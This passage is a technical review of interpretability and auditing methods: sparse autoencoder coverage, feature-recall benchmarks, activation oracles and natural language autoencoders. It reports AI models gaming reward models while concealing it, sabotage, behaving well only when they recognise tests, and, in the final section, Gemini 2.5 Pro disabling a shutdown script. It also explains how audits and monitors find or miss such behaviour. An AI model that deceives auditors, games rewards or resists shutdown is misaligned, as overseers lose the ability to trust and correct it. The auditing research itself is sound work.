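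Later work suggests that part of the error depends on the training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs, both for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left less error, and a linear map could predict less of what remained. The general-purpose SAEs had left out linear structure that an SAE could have learned.

Nobody has established why some error seems to remain no matter how large the dictionary gets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that approximating curved representations more closely, such as the circles for digits, may take more dictionary entries, but that curvature alone doesn't prove that some error must remain. It also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so two papers that report a percentage of it may be measuring different things.

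### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains the right features. Delisle and Tan prove this for activations that vary along a single direction. Take the direction (1, 0, 0) and two dictionaries with two entries each:

| Dictionary | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.87, 0) | (0.5, −0.87, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
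| B | (0.5, 0, 0.87) | (0.5, 0, −0.87) | (1, 0, 0) |

A and B both rebuild the direction exactly, but neither contains it. Every entry in A has an overlap of only 0.25 with every entry in B, and tilting the entries further from the true direction can make that overlap arbitrarily small. A penalty on total activity would favour a single entry along the true direction, but an SAE whose only constraint is a cap of two or more on the number of active entries would not.

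In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in practice. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct settings, 3,200 entries and about 20 active at once, which a researcher studying a real model wouldn't know. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

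The researchers also trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while restricting what they could learn. In one version the entries kept their random starting directions, and in another they had to stay within about 37 degrees of them. A third kept the encoder's weights random, which largely fixed the texts that would activate each entry. On standard tests, such SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

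| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features, let alone most of them.

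### Checking for features the model should have

A more direct test of coverage is to choose a set of concepts that a model can clearly recall and count how many appear in its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues did this with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. For each concept, they put its name in a prompt, took the five most active entries at the last token and used the model to describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

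They repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category. The main factor was how often a concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. A concept had an even chance of its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, meaning those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

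| Entries in the dictionary | Live entries, roughly | Frequency for an even chance, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries. Researchers could then use the pattern to predict which kinds of features a dictionary will miss without first identifying them. However, the SAE's training text closely resembled Claude's, so the study could not separate the effects of a concept's rarity in each. A trigger that was common in a model's training data but absent from the SAE's might not fit the pattern.

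A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 60% figure is therefore the share of boroughs with their own entry, and the reconstruction may contain information about others.

This measure also doesn't estimate what share of all the model's features the dictionary contains. Boroughs and elements have names that a researcher can look up, and features for other concepts may be easier or harder to find. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, but thought they had probably found orders of magnitude too few. They expected that finding all of them with their method would take much more computing power than training the model had.

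### Benchmarks with known answers

Recall, the share of a known set of features that a method finds, is easier to calculate when researchers create the features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, as "dog" and "animal" would. They make every feature a direction, which is the situation SAEs are designed for.

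The best SAE detected its features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The type of SAE with the best reconstruction was among the worst at recovering features, so reconstruction error would have been a poor basis for choosing an SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, this type's reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse.

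These scores provide little information about the features that have no entry. The F1 score averages over each SAE's 4,096 entries, with each entry matched to the feature it fits best, so even a perfect score would leave at least 12,288 features without an entry of their own. The benchmark's other main score, which compares directions, also averages only over matched pairs when the dictionary is smaller than the set of features. A measure of coverage has to divide by the number of planted features instead.

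Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose fewer entries than features because they expect the same of real models. But they had to guess how many features a real model has and how those features are related, and they list "unknown unknowns" among the benchmark's limitations. The results are most useful when a method fails, because an SAE that misses simple planted features is unlikely to find everything in a language model. Success would not guarantee the same recall on real features.

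For real text, the concepts noted by human annotators can serve as the known set. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) averaged a model's activations over each of 200 summaries of US bills and 200 Wikipedia passages, then used three methods to name five concepts in each average. One method used an SAE, and another used a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The third was an agent that searched a database of 26 million activations for similar ones and read the text around them. A language model judged how many of the annotators' concepts each method had covered. The agent covered the most on both datasets.

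At first, though, the agent missed the subject matter of the bills because its database contained few legal documents. Adding more fixed this. The researchers noticed the gap because they knew what the bills were about. If both the database and the annotations had lacked a topic, the coverage score would not have revealed it. The researchers also had the judge compare the concepts with the passage itself, to depend less on the annotators. Both versions of the score measure coverage of what is in the text, but the model may use only part of that.

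### Estimating the number of unseen features

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes the case of Alexander Corbet, who trapped butterflies for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. If Φᵢ is the number of species caught i times, and t is the length of further trapping divided by the time already spent, a formula by Good and Toulmin predicts the number of new species:

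U = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For two more years, t = 1, and the 15 counts the paper lists give 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. The formula works badly for much longer periods. For four more years, t = 2, and the fifteenth term alone is 2¹⁵ × 6 = 196,608.

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extends the Good-Turing method to observations that can each have several features, as a sentence does. The expected number of new features in the next observation is roughly the number of features seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If researchers examine 200 randomly chosen inputs and find 30 features that each appear in only one input, they should expect 30/200 = 0.15 new features in the next input, or about one every seven inputs. If only two features had appeared once, they would expect about one every 100 inputs.

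This is the closest any of these methods comes to counting unknown features, but it covers only features that are unseen because they are rare. Corbet could not use his counts to predict species that would never enter his traps. Similarly, if a method overlooks a complex feature every time it appears, the estimate leaves that feature out. The estimate also assumes that the next inputs come from the same source as the earlier ones. A low estimate means that more of the same search would find few new features, but a different method might still find many.

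### What an author can claim

The measures support narrower statements than authors may be tempted to make:

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of 0.83 | These features recover 83% of the model's accuracy above chance on this test set | We found 83% of the features the model uses |
| 65% of variance explained | The dictionary rebuilds 65% of the variance in this layer on this text | The dictionary contains 65% of the layer's features |
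| Entries for 60% of boroughs | We found no separate entry for about 40% of boroughs | The model does not know those boroughs |
| A probe for X performs at chance | This probe did not detect X in this layer on these inputs | The model does not represent X |

The claim that a model does not represent X is the hardest of these to support. A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the method finds a larger share of the features that exist. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a separate feature for X, and finds no entry for it in a dictionary with 60% recall on similar concepts. The probability that the feature exists falls from 50% to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If X is so rare that recall is only 5%, the probability falls only to about 49%.

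Researchers can strengthen a claim that a model doesn't represent X by testing the same search on a model known to represent X. For example, they can train several copies of the original model to use X and report how many times the search finds it. If the search succeeds in 19 of 20 copies and fails in the original, that is good evidence that the original doesn't represent X in the same way. The search could still have missed a weaker or different representation of X in the original, because training a copy to use X may make the feature unusually easy to find.

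A claim about which features matter should specify the outcome and the inputs. The four film concepts matter for sorting reviews like those in the test, and their high completeness makes it unlikely that another feature has a large effect on average accuracy for such reviews. It doesn't rule out a feature that matters on only a few reviews, or one that a listed concept stands in for because the two usually occur together.

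For rare but serious effects, the number of inputs tested is more informative than an average score. If a list of features reproduces the model's output on 30,000 randomly chosen inputs without a single failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs from the same source. This test can't rule out a trigger that someone has deliberately kept out of the test data.

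## Audits of large language models for unspecified problems

An auditor who asks whether anything is wrong with a language model has no particular property to label, and so no labelled examples to train a probe on. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *AuditBench* with 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Some flatter users, some argue against regulating AI, and some praise everything that researchers from the AI company Anthropic show them but treat other people normally. Few auditors would have a probe for the last behaviour. Auditors can still start from a list of likely problems, search the model without a list, or train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words.

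### Probes for deception and emotion

Deception should be near the top of any list of things to probe for, because a deceptive model could conceal its other problems. The successful probe for a hidden harmful policy shows that probing can work well when researchers know what they are looking for. In a general audit they don't, and what the probe can detect depends on which examples of deception they choose. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, December 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". If 90% of the lies in its test set contain an admission but only 10% of lies in real use do, its catch rate falls from 90% to 10%. Even a perfect deception probe would miss a model that gives bad medical advice without representing the advice as false.

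Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a much longer list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and looked for each concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They picked emotions because AI assistants often express enthusiasm, concern and frustration but seldom mention hunger or tiredness outside role play. They add that the same method could extract many other concepts, and that they aren't claiming the model represents emotions more strongly than those.

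The model wrote its own training examples. For each emotion it produced 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all, of which the researchers read 300 to check that the intended emotion was there. They averaged the activations within each story, starting from the 50th token, and then across all the stories for one emotion. If h̄ₑ is that average for emotion e, the emotion's vector is

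vₑ = h̄ₑ − (h̄₁ + h̄₂ + … + h̄₁₇₁) / 171.

The subtraction removes whatever the emotions have in common, so each vector depends on the whole list. If the list had contained only unpleasant emotions, the subtraction would have removed their shared unpleasantness, and the vector for "desperate" would have pointed in a different direction. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, which had sometimes affected the readings. They expect some confounders from the stories to remain.

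The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller, the readings changed as the number of milligrams went from safe to dangerous, although the rest of the message stayed the same. To test whether the model uses the vectors, the researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that won half its comparisons with an equal rival would win about 77% of them after the first change and 15%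 after the second.

An intervention showed that these directions affect the model's choices, so that finding doesn't require a complete list. But attributing the choices to emotion in particular depends on what the list includes. The activities ranged from helpful to unsafe, so a vector for harmlessness might predict the choices just as well, and it might overlap with "blissful". The "desperate" vector also made the words "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it may partly represent urgency or money trouble.

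### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a test of open search. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and others who did not know the objective practised finding it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later audited this model again and describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes that include chocolate and one against telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

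A probe for chocolate in recipes could succeed on this model without revealing its objective. An auditor might even find all 47 habits without learning that they serve a single purpose, which is to exploit reward-model errors described in the model's training data. In the later audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore counted a report as successful only if it showed that the model had knowledge of these errors.

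AI agents have since taken on the same task. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) gave chat, data analysis and interpretability tools to an agent, which found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. An auditor can therefore gain a lot from starting over without its earlier hypotheses, provided that someone recognises the right answer among the wrong ones.

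The usefulness of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in an audit depends on its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents in the 2025 work succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The successful SAE may therefore have helped partly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. When the researchers repeated the audit with an SAE trained on generic text, it did not reliably help the agents succeed. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a flawed reward model. This fits the earlier finding that dictionaries tend to miss concepts that are rare in their training text. Google DeepMind's team still counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, which is fair if the auditor has suitable data.

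Agents with all of the model's training data did worse than agents with only the text from the first stage, because they assumed that the problem came from the later stages and searched mostly there. Agents with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Although the agents with all the data had no list of features, their assumption misdirected their search as a bad list would have.

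### A wider test of auditing tools

Finding out which tools work in general requires auditing more than one model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of their 14 behaviours into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B and taught the models not to admit to them. An agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per audit, and one correct guess counted as success.

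With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts, without looking inside the audited model, and raised success to more than 50%. One of them found the models that favour Anthropic's researchers. It prompted the audited model to write messages from different kinds of users, and the model, which had trained on conversations with Anthropic staff, wrote some that began by mentioning a job at Anthropic. When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with exaggerated praise, so nobody had to guess beforehand that Anthropic staff were the group to test.

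SAEs helped less, with one clear success. In some of the models that argue against AI regulation, conversation alone never revealed the behaviour. The SAE tool listed the features most active across 50 generic prompts, including groups about AI governance and regulatory frameworks. The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions on regulation and confirmed it with targeted questions. This is close to how Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using SAEs, which is to find candidate topics with the dictionary and test them with another method.

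Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without an agent and asked whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that passed this test did little to help the agents. An agent might use a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, fail to pick the relevant SAE features out of a long list, or see the hidden behaviour and mistake it for an incidental habit. A method can therefore reveal the right feature without the auditor discovering it, and measures of coverage don't account for these failures.

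These results all come from models with planted problems, so they can't show how often auditors raise false alarms about harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to find. With so few models, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, or the false-alarm rate as high as 78%, each at 95% confidence.

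### Comparing a model before and after training

Auditors who have an earlier version of a model can narrow the search to what training changed. For the same input x, they compute

Δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x).

Comparing two versions of a model cancels out the features that both represent in the same way. This leaves far less to examine, and auditors don't have to name a feature first. The comparison also cancels out problems that the earlier version already had, so a small difference is no evidence that the later version is sound.

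Auditors can also compare two versions of a model by the words each favours. Diff Mining, a method listed on the publications page of the research programme MATS, extracts a set of tokens that indicates what a model's later training was about, and can group the tokens when the training had several aims. In models with implanted biases, it found more than a third of the biases. That is a good result without targeted probing, but the method may have missed well over half.

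A change between versions can also mislead auditors. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% may still be too low.

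The difficult step in this case was suspecting that the tests had stopped working. Once the researchers had named the concept, a simple contrast between prompts was enough to suppress it, and SAEs did no better. Nanda reports that in the team's own work, SAEs were also good for finding unexpected explanations, while probes and steering worked better for known concepts.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

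An SAE describes an activation as a list of features that still need names. A language model can instead learn to take an activation as input and describe it in text. The first large dataset for this, LatentQA (2024), used conversations in which a hidden instruction told the assistant how to behave, for example like a pirate. The researchers recorded the activations and trained a model to answer questions about them, such as what the assistant's tone was. They knew the correct answers from the instruction.

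Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method to general questions. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, one placeholder for each activation and a question in ordinary language. After the oracle's second layer has processed the prompt, the researchers add the activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

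h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 2) is scaled to that length, so it adds (0, 5) to h and gives (3, 9). An activation of (0, 20) gives the same result, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its length.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were LatentQA questions, and others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive. In the third kind, the oracle received the activations for up to 20 neighbouring tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text.

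Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty of these models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For another model, which followed encoded instructions without disclosing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models like these. On the AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that oracles were the best of the tools that examine a model's internals. In one group of models that oppose AI regulation, oracles raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88%, though their answers were sometimes too vague to help.

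An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything new. If it can reconstruct the original text from the activations, it can answer from the text as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The proof that different prompts produce different activations implies that the text is always recoverable in principle.

One way around this is to ask the oracle for facts that are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the open-weight models answered more than 80% of these questions correctly. The oracle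 can evidently read some knowledge that the text doesn't contain, but its failure to mention a fact is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

### Whether the questions become the new list

An oracle answers only the questions it is given. To learn the gender that a model had inferred for its user, Karvonen and colleagues asked about gender. For each secret, they wrote two questions and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. An auditor who doesn't know what the problem is can't choose questions this way. Questions are quicker to write than labelled datasets, so the auditor can check for many more possible problems, but will still miss any that the questions don't cover.

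Broad questions help somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice, and asked an oracle only what was happening in the text. An agent that read the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject, such as risky finance, and a higher score required recognizing that something was wrong with the advice. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

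The wording of a question can also influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In one wording they asked why the assistant had given an answer, and in another whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The oracles also confidently invented explanations, and one explained a reply about electronic locks with a theory about memorable brand names. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, a positive answer may come from the activation or from the question.

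### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder works like an SAE, except that the description in the middle is a piece of text. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and their training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes short summaries of what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The pair can then explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.
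2. The verbaliser writes new descriptions and receives a higher reward the smaller the error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The variance explained rises to between 60% and 80%.

No person labels the features, but human choices can still affect which ones the descriptions include. The prompt for the summaries suggests ten kinds of feature, including unfinished grammar, genre and the mood of an argument, and the researchers say that this stage "inevitably introduces unknown biases". The reward also favours high-variance features, as SAE training does, so the descriptions could omit a feature like the hard one in the planted networks with little loss of reward.

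The descriptions have led to a discovery that nobody was looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious hint of Russian in the message. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, then found such examples. They doubt they could have thought of a question to ask an oracle that would have led them to these examples.

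The method also worked on the hidden-objective model. In some runs, agents that could only converse with the model and read the descriptions identified the objective without access to training data. The descriptions presented the model's habits as known biases of reward models, and some mentioned the Oxford study. The verbaliser's own training text did not include the Oxford documents, but it already contained what the model under study had learned from them because it was a copy of that model.

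This audit was not fully blind, because the researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor with an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose and would have to train autoencoders at several, which would be expensive. The researchers also changed the grading instructions so that evidence from the model's internals would count, which was reasonable but favoured their method. The descriptions mainly helped agents see what the habits had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

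### Detecting invented descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, so a longer run is unlikely to cure them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare each claim with the text | Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations |
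| See whether a claim recurs at nearby tokens | True claims recurred more often |
| Delete a claim and rebuild the activation | Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but not reliably enough to judge a single claim |
| Edit the description and steer the model with the change | Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the planned rhyme in about half of attempts |

The first three checks apply to claims about the text, which anyone can read. The most important claims in an audit are about what the model represents but does not appear in its output. Only the intervention tests these, because there is nothing to compare them with directly. In one experiment, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, and the reward never appeared in its output but did appear in the descriptions. The researchers changed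 "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The original behaviour was fragile and did not reappear with the public version of the model.

To check their measure of the model's awareness of being tested, they looked at whether it changed when it should. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Awareness fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or 2 of 50, and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

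These percentages can't be used to estimate how often the model recognises a test. With 50 descriptions per response, one false mention in every 1,000 descriptions would mark about 5% of responses as aware. On a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the measure was too low because the model mentioned its suspicion in a small part of a long response, and the random tokens usually missed that part. The verbaliser produced its descriptions without being asked about tests, but the grader searched them only for that concept. The same descriptions may contain signs of other problems for which nobody has written a grader.

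Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token text would produce five million tokens. Auditors of longer texts therefore have to choose which activations to describe. Some features may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

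### Agents that propose a concept and test it

Balasubramanian and Feizi address invented descriptions by making an agent support its descriptions with evidence. The agent is not given the text behind the target activation, so it retrieves passages with similar activations and proposes a theme from them. It then averages the activations that fit the theme into a direction, removes that direction from the target, as amnesic probing does, and searches again with what is left. If passages on the same theme still come back, the direction was wrong or incomplete, and the agent has to revise it. If they disappear, the agent accepts the concept and looks for the next one. For one activation, it found song content first, then artists, then radio and charts. To decide between two explanations, the agent can also write passages that resemble the retrieved ones but lack the suspected concept, and compare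 their activations.

Each concept therefore comes with a direction that a researcher can test independently and a record of how the agent found it. The agent also repeated itself less than an activation oracle, which produced near-duplicates in 24% to 31% of its proposed concepts. But the deletion can also remove correlated features, so a theme may disappear for the wrong reason. The agent tends to find the most prominent themes first and stops after five, and it can propose only what the passages in its database suggest. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that oracles and SAEs share this last limit, because they found no sign that either method yet reveals more than a search through the method's training data would.

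### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's team now uses open search to generate hypotheses, which must then be confirmed on a concrete task. It recommends starting with the simplest method and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before checking whether the results help with such a task. In one test it cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations.

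Choosing a task in advance determines which discoveries will count, a drawback similar to the problem with probes. One reader of the post objected that nobody can predict the most important breakthroughs well enough to plan for them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest advances and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it argues that researchers already do too much undirected research because they enjoy it. The hidden-objective audit partly avoids the drawback because success is well defined but the auditors don't know what they have to find.

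Anthropic's interpretability researchers rely more on exploration. According to the same post, Jack Lindsey's team starts with a puzzling behaviour, tries features, probes and steering until it finds an explanation, and then uses concrete tasks mainly to confirm it. Google DeepMind's team considers this approach unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could copy it. Barez and colleagues treat such differences as part of a wider division in the field and distinguish six research orientations, including pragmatic work on concrete tasks, efforts to understand a network completely, and automated discovery.

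Anthropic combines open and targeted search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used unprompted descriptions to form hypotheses during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In future audits, they also plan to check for one named concept, unspoken awareness of being tested, using a tool they built to work without named concepts.
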